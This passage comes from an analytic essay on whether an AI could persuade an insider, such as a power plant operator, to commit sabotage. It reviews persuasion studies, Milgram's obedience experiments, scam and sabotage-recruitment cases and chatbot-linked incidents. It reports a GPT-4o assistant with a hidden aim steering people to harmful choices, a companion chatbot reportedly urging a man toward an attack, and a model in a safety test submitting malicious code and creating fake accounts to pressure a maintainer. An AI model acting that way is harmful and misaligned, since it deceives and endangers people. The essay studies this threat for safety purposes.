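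Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking, and five victims. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff contacted victims and built trust, then had to pass them to senior staff, who went after the money. All 34 insiders who were asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work, but none described a compound that had automated the whole relationship. The main reason was that trafficked workers still cost less. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling the final stage even after AI takes over the rest.

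So criminals with a lot of money at stake separate winning trust from exploiting it, and they give the second job to their best people. That fits the idea that getting someone to comply with a harmful request is harder than winning their trust. But the senior staff also run fake trading platforms and launder the proceeds, so they may be chosen for skills that have little to do with persuasion. The victims also think they are investing, so they don't see the request as harmful.

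### Choices that harm the person choosing

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had an AI steer people towards options that were bad for them. Their 233 participants imagined being someone who wanted, for example, a fitness tracker or advice about a quarrel with a friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, then talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant, while others talked to one with a hidden aim of steering them to a particular harmful option.

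In the emotional scenarios, 42% of decisions moved to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the figures were 61% and 28%. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) A third version, which also had a list of manipulative tactics from psychology, was no more effective. It may have been easier to spot, since 29% of the people it advised on purchases mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the manipulative assistant without the list.

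The study doesn't yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. It had no trained human for comparison, and the participants were spending imaginary money. They also didn't know which options were harmful. Someone who picks a tracker with hidden fees is like an operator who enters a command they believe is safe. The study is therefore decent evidence that AI could get people to commit sabotage unwittingly, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so knowingly.

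### Attachment to an AI companion

If deep trust makes people willing to do harm, those most attached to an AI should do the most for it. The evidence on this is thin. *The Bots of Persuasion*, a 2026 study of chatbots that ask for donations, found that people gave about €1.00 more for each extra point of closeness they reported feeling to the chatbot, and €0.92 more for each extra point of perceived competence. Neither result establishes causation, because generous people may simply rate chatbots more kindly.

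*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth in an experiment with 407 people. The chatbot argued against experts' recommendations in a fictional scenario. People who trusted it more were more easily persuaded and relied on it more, but warmth didn't produce these effects by raising trust. Friendliness in a single session may be too weak to show the effects of months of friendship.

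Longer contact seems to create attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who talked to an AI that sought a relationship became more interested in having an AI companion in future than people whose AI avoided one, by about 6 percentage points. But this measures wanting the AI's company, and people can want that without doing what the AI asks.

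The 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that people become attached to companions for comfort and also start to look after them. The caregiving may matter more for sabotage. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. An operator might refuse to break a pump for a companion that makes them feel good, but hesitate longer before refusing one that seems to be in danger. This is speculation, and the same review notes that researchers have yet to study attachment to AI systematically.

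Interviews can show that companions influence serious decisions, but not how often. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one man stopped taking medication and gave up therapy after his companion helped him manage stress in other ways. A woman in the same study took her medication more reliably because her companion nudged her. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to a close or a distant companion and then asked both groups to make a significant sacrifice.

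Some evidence suggests that a harmful request might weaken the trust behind it. In a July 2026 trial with 1,500 people in the UK, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Telling them only that it was an AI made no real difference. This supports Mercier's view that people become more vigilant once they see what a speaker wants, and a friend who asks someone to break a pump has made that plain. However, the warning in the trial came from the survey, and a friend would have a cover story ready.

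### From small favours to larger ones

The friend could start with innocent requests and build up to harmful ones. Psychologists have studied a short version of this since the 1960s under the name "foot in the door". *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reports that in the original experiment, 53% of people who had done a small favour agreed three days later to let researchers visit their homes, compared with 33% of those who had only promised the favour and 22% of those who had received no earlier request.

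Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined later experiments in which both requests were for good deeds, such as volunteering or giving to charity. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. A standard conversion turns that into a ratio of odds:

e^(0.44 × π/√3) ≈ 2.2

Multiplying the odds of agreement by 2.2 would raise the share of people who agree from 22% to about 38%, or from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand.

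The effect of one favour can't simply be multiplied across many, for several reasons. If it could, ten favours would multiply the odds by almost 3,000, and an operator who started with a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to sabotage would end up with an absurd chance of about three in four.

The 0.44 figure compares people who have already had one request with people who have had none. It doesn't measure the effect of a tenth favour after nine. If doing a favour works by making people see themselves as helpful, most of that change may come early. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, concluded that several psychological processes are involved, including reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing. More requests create more chances to trigger that urge.

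A sequence of requests also looks more powerful than it is because people who refuse drop out. Suppose half of operators grant every small favour and the other half have a 50% chance of granting each one. The friend will see 75% agree to the first favour. Of those, 83% will grant the second, and of those who grant both, 90% will grant the third. The agreement rate rises even though no operator has become more willing to agree. A long sequence helps the friend find compliant people, but it also gives them more chances to refuse. Even operators with a 95% chance of granting each request have only a 60% chance of granting all ten.

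The biggest problem is that sabotage is a different kind of request. A person who has signed up to help at a blood drive can give blood next and still be the same helpful person, but breaking a pump doesn't continue that pattern. Ferguson and colleagues also looked at what people do after behaving badly, using 132 results from more than 14,000 participants. They found no reliable evidence that one bad act leads to another. If anything, people tried to make up for it by doing somewhat more good afterwards (an effect of 0.27). That counts against a slide from skipped maintenance checks to serious damage, at least as a general tendency. However, the bad acts in the experiments were mild, and the participants had no friend urging them on.

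A popular explanation of such slides is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs, which they can relieve by changing the beliefs. An operator who has already done something wrong for the friend might decide that it wasn't so wrong. Support for the theory has weakened because a team that repeated one of the main experiments didn't get the expected result. Sleegers (2024) agrees with critics in *When Replication Fails* that this doesn't disprove the theory.

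People may agree to a request and then not carry it out. Some experiments start with a large request that people refuse, then follow it with a smaller one. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found that this method had a correlation of 0.14 with agreeing to the smaller request and only 0.08 with carrying it out. Both effects are small, and they come from partly different sets of studies. Still, an operator who agrees to a harmful request may have time to back out before acting on it.

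### Milgram's experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) provides much stronger evidence that ordinary people will do harm on request. Forty men came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a row of 30 that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts.

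Hardly anyone expected this result. Psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted that about 1% of participants would reach the last switch. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists predicted one in a thousand, which was too low by a factor of several hundred. The five-step table uses the same figure, as an illustration, for the chance that an operator agrees to a harmful request. Intuitions about what people would never do deserve less confidence than they usually get, including the intuition that operators would never agree to such a request.

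Milgram ran many versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results of 21 of them, with 740 participants in all, and found that 44% had gone to the end. The versions that bear most on the operator are these:

| What changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version: experimenter in the room, victim shouting from next door | 25 of 40 |
| Somebody else works the switches while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
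| Experimenter leaves, but can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and puts another volunteer in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves and another volunteer merely suggests raising the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| Two other volunteers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant has to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
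| Victim is a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

(The "other volunteers" were actors too.)

Distance can both weaken and strengthen an online friend's influence over the operator. Obedience fell to about a third of its usual level when the experimenter was out of the room, as an online friend always is. But it rose when the victim was further away or when somebody else carried out the harmful act, and a broken pump would mostly hurt customers the operator will never meet. Colleagues on shift are much closer, so the version of the experiment in which the victim was a friend or relative is a better guide to whether the operator would endanger them. Most people refused in that version.

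The last row is the most reassuring. When participants chose the shock level themselves, only one in 40 went up to the maximum, and the average shock was below the level at which the victim first showed discomfort. Very few people wanted to hurt him. Participants gave the stronger shocks because someone in charge kept telling them to, and an online friend has no authority at the plant.

The two versions with another volunteer are harder to interpret. Only four of 20 participants went to the end when an equal suggested raising the shocks, but 11 of 20 did when the experimenter had put that equal in charge. The first result alone seems to show that people don't do harm for someone without authority, but Haslam and colleagues think the lack of an order mattered more than the lack of status. Their analysis even linked illegitimate authority to slightly more obedience, though they suspect that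 result is unreliable. Groups of 20 are too small to settle the question. The volunteer was also a stranger, and Milgram never tested orders from someone the participant loved.

There are also old doubts about what the participants believed. The experimenter assured anyone who asked that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, and many participants seem to have been suspicious of the set-up. Orne and Evans had the same problem when their participants threw acid. Recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published procedure allowed. So the 65% shouldn't be taken as the share of people who will knowingly injure someone.

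Newer research avoids part of this problem by using real shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) ordered about 800 volunteers to send mild but real shocks to another person. Only 27 disobeyed, 21 of them out of concern for the other person. The participants knew the shocks were real, but they also had good reason to think a university laboratory wouldn't let them do serious harm.

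### Whether people would still obey

In 2006, Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's experiment with 70 adults. To spare them distress, he stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out. *Replicating Milgram* (2009) reports only slightly less obedience than in the 1960s. The magazine *The Psychologist* reports that 70% were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment. Of the people who went past that point in Milgram's experiment, 79% went on to the end. If the same share of Burger's willing participants had done so, about 55% of all his participants would have reached the end.

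A Polish experiment found even more obedience up to that point. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report that 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. The researchers expected participants to obey less if they had first taught the victim something instead of only testing him, and the results partly supported this. Even a short period of working with someone may make it harder to hurt them, and operators have often worked with their colleagues for years.

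Experiments with machines as the authority are still small. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* compared a human coach with two kinds of robot, using Milgram-style prompts, but had only ten people in each of its six groups. With groups that small, a difference between 50% and 80% obedience could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is better for people who delegate wrongdoing to an AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes earlier research by Köbis and colleagues, who found that people lied for money more when they could delegate the decision to an AI. They lied even more when they could give the AI a broad goal than when they had to specify the rules. This resembles the version of Milgram's experiment in which 37 of 40 people obeyed because someone else worked the switches. An operator who would never close the wrong valve by hand might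 find it easier to give an AI agent a vague instruction and not ask what it did.

### Orders by telephone

Obedience didn't collapse in every study where the orders came from a distance. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses on real hospital wards and tell them to give a patient an excessive dose of a drug. According to a Macmillan textbook, 21 of the 22 nurses would have given it, even though they were trained professionals responsible for keeping patients safe.

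The nurses who complied weren't knowingly sabotaging their patients' care, though. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, and the rest hadn't noticed. Most of Milgram's participants, who could hear a man screaming, stopped when the experimenter left the room, while the nurses heard nothing alarming and obeyed a voice on the telephone. Whether the person can see the harm seems to matter more than whether the authority is present.

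A friend could exploit this by posing as an engineer from head office, and hoax callers have tried similar things outside the laboratory. But the plant has a simple defence, because an operator who gets a strange instruction from head office can ask the person at the next desk about it. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes Rank and Jacobson's 1977 repeat of the hospital study, in which nurses who could discuss the order with others were less likely to comply. Asking a colleague about an instruction from a secret friend is much more awkward.

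### Obeying for the sake of a cause

Milgram thought that obedient people stop feeling responsible for their actions because they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who collected Milgram's results) and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people obey when they identify with the authority and believe in its goals. Milgram's participants thought they were helping science, and many were still glad to have helped after he told them the truth about the experiment.

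Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's prompts when they hesitated. People tended to continue if he said the experiment required it, but typically refused if he told them they had no other choice. That is hard to explain if people simply follow orders. However, he gave the direct order only to people who had already resisted several times, and they were presumably the most stubborn.

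Other evidence for the theory is mixed. Haslam and Reicher point out that obedience fell when Milgram moved from Yale to a commercial office, where people might care less about the science. *Meta-Milgram* found no significant effect of the setting after controlling for the other differences. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea online with a harmless imitation of Milgram's task. In two studies, participants continued longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science. A third study didn't find this difference.

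If Haslam and Reicher are even partly right, the absence of formal authority protects the plant less than Milgram's free-choice version suggests. The friend wouldn't need to be the operator's boss if the operator joined it in a cause and came to see the pump as an obstacle to that cause. An AI could do far more to build that commitment in six months than an experimenter could in an hour. But the AI would still have to find a cause that the operator cares about more than the people who depend on the plant, while Milgram's participants didn't have to be won over to science because they had volunteered for it.

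### What an authority can offer that a friend can't

An authority makes it easier for people to do harm by taking some of the responsibility from them. When one of Milgram's participants asked who would take responsibility for the victim, the experimenter said that he would. The nurses could assume that a doctor had thought about the dose. A friend who asks the operator to break a pump can't offer either reassurance, because the operator knows more about the pump and is the person the police will want to question.

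Refusing a friend is also easier in one way than defying Milgram's experimenter, because the operator can close the laptop and think about it overnight. Milgram's participants had a stern man standing behind them and no time to think. But refusing a friend is harder in another way, because the operator may lose someone they talk to every night. The participants risked only a stranger's good opinion by walking out, and they could keep their $4.50 whatever they did.

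No experiment has tested whether that loss could ever matter as much to the operator as prison and the harm to colleagues. Loyalty to a friend gave participants in Milgram's laboratory a reason to stop, whereas it would give the operator a reason to go on. The operator's loyalty to colleagues would be a reason to stop.

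## What remote recruiters, scammers and chatbots have led people to do

David Slater, a retired US Army officer, was a civilian US Air Force employee with a Top Secret clearance. In early 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, he was messaging someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, this person regularly asked him for secret information and called him her "secret informant love". He sent details from classified briefings, including information about military targets and Russia's capabilities. A judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000, according to AFOSI's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*.

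Slater's case is unusually close to the power plant operator's. He was an insider, he dealt with the other person online, and the official account of his guilty plea doesn't mention any payment. He admitted acting willfully, so he knew he was breaking the rules.

It is less clear that he knew he was doing harm. He admitted having reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but helping Ukraine, as his own government was doing, would fit the second description. He could have believed he was helping a woman in a country under attack without thinking he was hurting anybody. The US attorney said his military experience should have made him suspicious of her motives, which suggests he wasn't suspicious enough. Leaking a secret also causes no visible damage, whereas the operator would see the pump stop.

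Shan Hanes, chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency wallet between May and July 2023. He had fallen for "pig butchering", a fraud in which scammers win someone's trust online and steer them into a fake investment. The bank failed, its investors lost $9 million, and a judge sentenced him to 24 years and five months in prison. An official quoted in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024) said he embezzled "to cover his personal losses". Prosecutors said the scam appealed to his greed, according to NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency ‘pig butchering’ scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison*.

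Hanes knew that the money wasn't his, and the US Department of Justice accused him of scheming to hide the losses. But he presumably expected to get the money back, since he would have had no reason to keep investing in something he knew was worthless. He knowingly committed a crime without wanting its main result. The scammers destroyed the bank even though they only wanted money. The equivalent of Hanes at the plant would be an operator who secretly breaks a safety rule, sure they can fix everything before anyone notices.

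The prospect of prison deterred neither man, so fear of the law may protect the plant less than it seems to. But both men could tell themselves that nobody would get hurt, and a friend who openly asks the operator to break a pump gives no reason to believe that.

### Paid saboteurs in Europe

Since 2022, Russia has recruited people across Europe, often through the messaging app Telegram, to burn buildings, scout targets and vandalise religious sites. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, keeps a dataset of such incidents with the think tank GLOBSEC. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), ICCT's update to the dataset, covers 151 incidents up to February 2026 and 172 people who took part in them.

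| Characteristic | Share of the 172 perpetrators |
|---|---|
| No formal tie to Russian intelligence | about 95% |
| Acted with at least one other person | about 90% |
| Travelled to the target country for the job | about half |
| Had a criminal record | 26% |
| Clearly supported the Kremlin | 15% |
| Were 21 or younger | 15% |

Money was the most important motive. Even among those who sympathised with the Kremlin, all but one also acted for money. Most of the travellers were paid only a few hundred euros, while committed supporters often got several thousand, arguably because they were willing to attempt more sophisticated attacks.

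Recruiters often started people on simple tasks for tiny sums, then gave them more serious tasks for more pay. That looks like the foot-in-the-door effect, but the rising pay makes it impossible to tell how much the earlier tasks contributed. Some recruiters also moved too fast for friendship to matter. Security Outlines' *The Digital Frontline* describes a 17-year-old in Ukraine who advertised for remote work on Telegram and heard from a recruiter less than 30 minutes later. The recruiter told him to set fire to a van belonging to a conscription centre, and then to plant a bomb in another.

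Courts have examined one of these attacks in detail. On 20 March 2024, a fire at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, caused about £1.3 million in damage and costs. Firms there sent humanitarian aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire injured nobody, though there were flats a few metres away. The organiser, Dylan Earl, was a 20-year-old drug dealer who had been in touch over Telegram with two anonymous accounts acting for the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor. Earl passed the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, whom he knew from college, and Mensah recruited two more men.

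In the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the judge found that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed". She didn't believe his claim to be a lonely young man whom the Wagner accounts had groomed, but accepted that bullying and isolation might explain why the accounts attracted him. She thought his enthusiasm for Russia might have been role play.

ICCT, however, lists the group led by Earl among its ideological "believers". The judge's view deserves more weight because she had seen his messages and heard the evidence at trial. The other four didn't know about the Russian connection until after the fire. If ICCT has misjudged other recruits in the same way, the true share of believers is below 15%.

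All five still knew they were helping to burn somebody's property, so this was knowing sabotage. Reeves said someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". After the fire, when he and Mensah knew who was behind it, both were willing to discuss further attacks for money, although Reeves may only have been trying to get the fee he felt Earl owed him. The five men received between seven and nine years in custody for the arson alone. The jury acquitted their driver of knowing involvement.

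They were paid less than they had hoped. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence he received it. Reeves was expecting £8,000 until Earl told him the job hadn't met Wagner's standards. Earl said he had received €5,000.

### Whether money did what trust did not

In these European cases, recruiters persuaded people mainly with money. That doesn't show that trust would have failed, because the recruiters seldom seem to have spent months building it, and they had little reason to when they could hire an arsonist for a few hundred euros.

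None of ICCT's five types of perpetrator is an insider. The types are young people, members of diasporas from former Soviet states, criminals and extremists, believers, and travellers. Many perpetrators were poor or in debt, and they did not need a job inside a building to set fire to its exterior. A few hundred euros would be a poor offer to an operator who could lose a salary and a career, so a recruiter who needs inside access may have to use something else. Earl found one possible insider, an online contact who claimed to be in the British armed forces and offered to get him any information he wanted, as long as it was "nothing too crazy".

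Trust mattered too, but mostly between people who knew each other offline. The Wagner accounts only had to win over Earl, who then recruited others, and they brought in their own friends. ICCT notes a similar pattern among Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas, whose recruiter was often someone they knew before the war. An AI system that persuaded one operator might likewise rely on that operator to persuade a colleague.

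The authorities stopped only a minority of the known plots. The first version of the dataset, which DW also describes, covers 110 incidents. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that attackers carried out 89 of them and the authorities foiled 21. The police later caught many of the attackers, but the share is hard to estimate. The updated dataset lists little more than one known perpetrator per incident, although about 90% of these perpetrators worked with somebody else. Repeat attacks by the same groups may explain part of this, but many accomplices have probably never been identified.

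Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible. ICCT's dataset contains only 15 German incidents over four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on what researchers believe about recruits' motives. Researchers can study only the recruits who were caught, and those may well be younger, clumsier and more desperate for money than the rest.

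### Arson on the orders of false officials

Telephone scammers in Russia have persuaded people to commit arson for reasons other than greed. In *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025), the independent outlet Mediazona counted 187 such attacks since the start of the full-scale war: six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. The targets included military recruitment offices, banks and police cars. The callers posed as officials and usually took the victim's savings first. Then they convinced the victim that starting a fire would help the security services catch criminals.

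Zhumagul Kurbanova, 66, set fire to the door of a recruitment office in St Petersburg in August 2023. She went home expecting thanks, and didn't realise she was in trouble when two plainclothes officers came to her door that night. A military court sentenced her to 10 years in prison. Another St Petersburg pensioner, also sentenced to 10 years, had received "hundreds of calls" in the month before she tried to burn down a recruitment office, according to Russian reports cited by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

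Both women knew they were starting a fire, so this was knowing sabotage even though they acted on a false story. None of the convicted scam victims in Mediazona's investigation had a clear anti-war position, and character references often described them as patriots, so the callers don't seem to have simply found people who already wanted to attack the army.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that talk can't get an unwilling person to commit sabotage. These people were always willing to help the police, and the callers only lied to them about how, so a sceptic could still defend the claim. But it would then be much less reassuring, because the operator would be safe only from a friend who has no good cover story.

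Rewards, threats and earlier losses influenced victims alongside persuasion. The callers promised Kurbanova less than $500 and threatened her with a debt of about $10,000 if she refused. Many victims had just lost everything and hoped to get it back. But at least one woman set a fire without having sent the scammers any money, so an earlier loss wasn't essential.

The Russian government has little sympathy for the arsonists, who have an obvious reason to say that somebody tricked them. Yet its Prosecutor General's Office and Interior Ministry publicly warned about the same fraud in August 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities issue warning over phone scammers* (2023). Courts still treated the fires as intentional crimes, though they gave suspended sentences in 30 of the 56 cases whose outcome Mediazona could establish.

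The warnings didn't end the campaign. Scammers organised 65 attacks in two weeks in December 2024, more than a year later.

In the decade up to 2004, a caller posing as a policeman persuaded managers of American fast-food restaurants over the phone to detain and strip-search their staff. Investigators and reporters linked about 70 such calls in some 30 states. At a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004, an assistant manager held an 18-year-old employee in an office for hours and left her with the manager's fiancé, who sexually assaulted her on the caller's instructions. The manager then asked a maintenance worker to take over, but he refused and the hoax ended. The fiancé went to prison and the manager received probation. A jury acquitted the man accused of making the call.

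Unlike the nurses who obeyed a telephoned order, the Kentucky manager and her fiancé could see how distressed the young woman was, and they still obeyed a stranger on the phone. They had known him for a few hours at most, and he paid them nothing. So a false authority can sometimes get people to do serious harm far more quickly than a friend could. But a manager may think the law requires her to obey a policeman, and one person who didn't accept the story was enough to end the hoax.

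### Chatbots and people in crisis

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, walked up to a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to a companion chatbot he called Sarai on the Replika app. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so. It also reassured him when he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned.

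Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he began using the chatbot. Hilliard (2023), in *R v Chail*, found that he had thought of it earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement, and another thought it might have strengthened his intentions. Chail also told a doctor that the hope of being with Sarai, the chatbot, after death had been quite a big motive. On these findings, the chatbot encouraged an existing plan and perhaps added a reason for it, but Chail was losing touch with reality, so the case doesn't show a chatbot persuading a mentally stable person.

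The same chatbot may also have led Chail to abandon his plan to kill the Queen. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up, and Hilliard accepted this explanation. A persuader who wanted the attack to happen would not have given him a reason to stop. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a chatbot with a goal could achieve, though it suggests that a few words from a companion can strongly influence someone in his condition.

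Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google in March 2026. The lawsuit accuses the company's chatbot, Gemini, of guiding Gavalas, 36, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026). The complaint alleges that Gemini had convinced him that it was conscious, that they were in love and that he had to lead a war to free it, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*.

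Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for travel planning and help with writing, according to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*. On 29 September he went to the airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. Gemini had allegedly told him the truck was carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came. He killed himself on 2 October, after further encouragement from the chatbot, according to the lawsuit. Google has said that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are "not perfect".

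If the complaint is accurate, Gemini led a man with a steady job from travel planning to an attempted attack in about two months, with no human directing it. That would be much closer to persuading a settled person than anything in Chail's case. But the account comes from one side in a lawsuit. The New Republic describes Gavalas as apparently "normal" and "well-adjusted" at the start of 2025, but a court would need to examine that. Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence about when Chail had become ill and still could not name a date. Nobody can know, either, what Gavalas would have done if a truck had arrived.

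Some cases like these would happen even if chatbots had no effect. About 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year, so among a chatbot's 100 million users, roughly 25,000 would be expected to do so. Some will tell it about their delusions, and a few will be dangerous. To find out whether chatbots make such cases more common, researchers would have to compare rates among similar people who do and don't use them. But if the messages show that Gemini sent Gavalas to the airport, coincidence couldn't explain why he went to that one on that day.

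Neither chatbot was working for someone who wanted sabotage. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came closer when it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

### The people who refused

Almost everybody in these cases did what the recruiter, scammer or chatbot wanted, or at least set out to. The proportion is so high mostly because people who refuse don't end up in court. An operator who blocks the sender of a strange request has usually committed no crime and has no story for the press.

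Occasionally a refusal becomes public for another reason. Petr Vetchinkin, an 18-year-old student in Moscow, killed himself shortly before New Year 2025. His mother said that strangers had been calling and messaging him that day, and that he had refused their instructions to commit a terrorist act. Mediazona also reports that most people who lose money to the scammers break off contact afterwards, but it has no count of how many of the others hung up when asked to commit arson.

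The 187 Russian attacks are hard to interpret without knowing how many people the callers asked. If they asked 1,000 people, nearly one in five requests led to an attack, and the sceptics are badly wrong about ordinary people. If they asked 100,000, the rate was about one in 500, which roughly fits the middle view. The callers presumably know roughly how many people they asked, and the scam compounds whose workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed presumably know the same about their own targets, but neither group has a reason to share its figures.

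The London case gives a very rough sense of how few people accept such offers. The Telegram channel Grey Zone, which had more than 500,000 subscribers, published at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 inviting people in Europe to contact one of the accounts that Earl dealt with. Even if all 172 of ICCT's perpetrators had come from that channel, they would be only about one in 2,900 of its subscribers. But the perpetrators came from many places, and many subscribers probably lived in Russia or never saw the advertisements. The share of people who answer an advertisement is also a poor guide to how many would agree after months of friendship.

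Nobody has published even a rough count of the people with security clearances who, like Slater, met an online love interest seeking secrets but told her nothing, or of the bank executives who, like Hanes, lost their own savings to a scam but left the bank's money alone. MI5 has counted more than 20,000 people approached by suspected Chinese spies, but that count doesn't come with the number who agreed.

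Some successful persuasion also goes unrecorded. If an operator secretly breaks a pump for a friend, the damage may look like ordinary wear, and neither of them will report it. Unrecorded refusals make persuasion look more powerful than it is, and undetected sabotage has the opposite effect. Refusals are probably far more common than undetected sabotage, but a single undetected insider could matter more than thousands of refusals.

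The legal process also distorts the record of why people did it. Prosecutors can show a jury evidence of payments, but affection mostly leaves none. A recruit who took €5,000 and also wanted to impress his new friends will probably be recorded as having acted for money. Defendants have a reason to say that someone manipulated them, as Earl did, because it may shorten their sentence.

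## How precisely one person can be modelled, and what the precision adds

The recruiters and scammers in these cases often knew little about the people they approached. An online friend with six months of a power plant operator's messages would know far more, and believers in superhuman persuasion expect this kind of knowledge to be an AI system's biggest advantage. They argue that an AI can predict how this particular operator will react, and that better prediction brings more influence. The first claim could be true without the second, because an AI could predict the operator's reactions accurately and still be unable to change them.

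Researchers use digital twins to test how precisely one person can be modelled. A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to predict that person's answers or choices. To test what the precision adds, researchers give a persuader facts about the listener and measure whether it becomes more persuasive.

### Predicting a person and predicting the average

A model can be accurate overall without capturing any differences between individuals. Suppose 80 out of 100 operators say they would report a stranger who asked about the plant's security. A model that predicts "yes" for all of them is right 80% of the time, but an attacker couldn't use it to work out which 20 operators to approach.

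AI is already fairly good at predicting groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys 84.3% of the time. Individuals have proved much harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how American children would be doing at age 15, using thousands of facts about each family collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and only about 5% for outcomes such as eviction or a parent losing a job. A simple model using four facts about each family did almost as well.

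The teams mostly used older statistical methods, and large language models have since made some kinds of prediction more accurate. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for around two hours each. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview and survey answers, then predicted their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

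| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
| AI with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers, so they captured real information about individuals. Demographic facts alone barely improved on guessing the most common answer.

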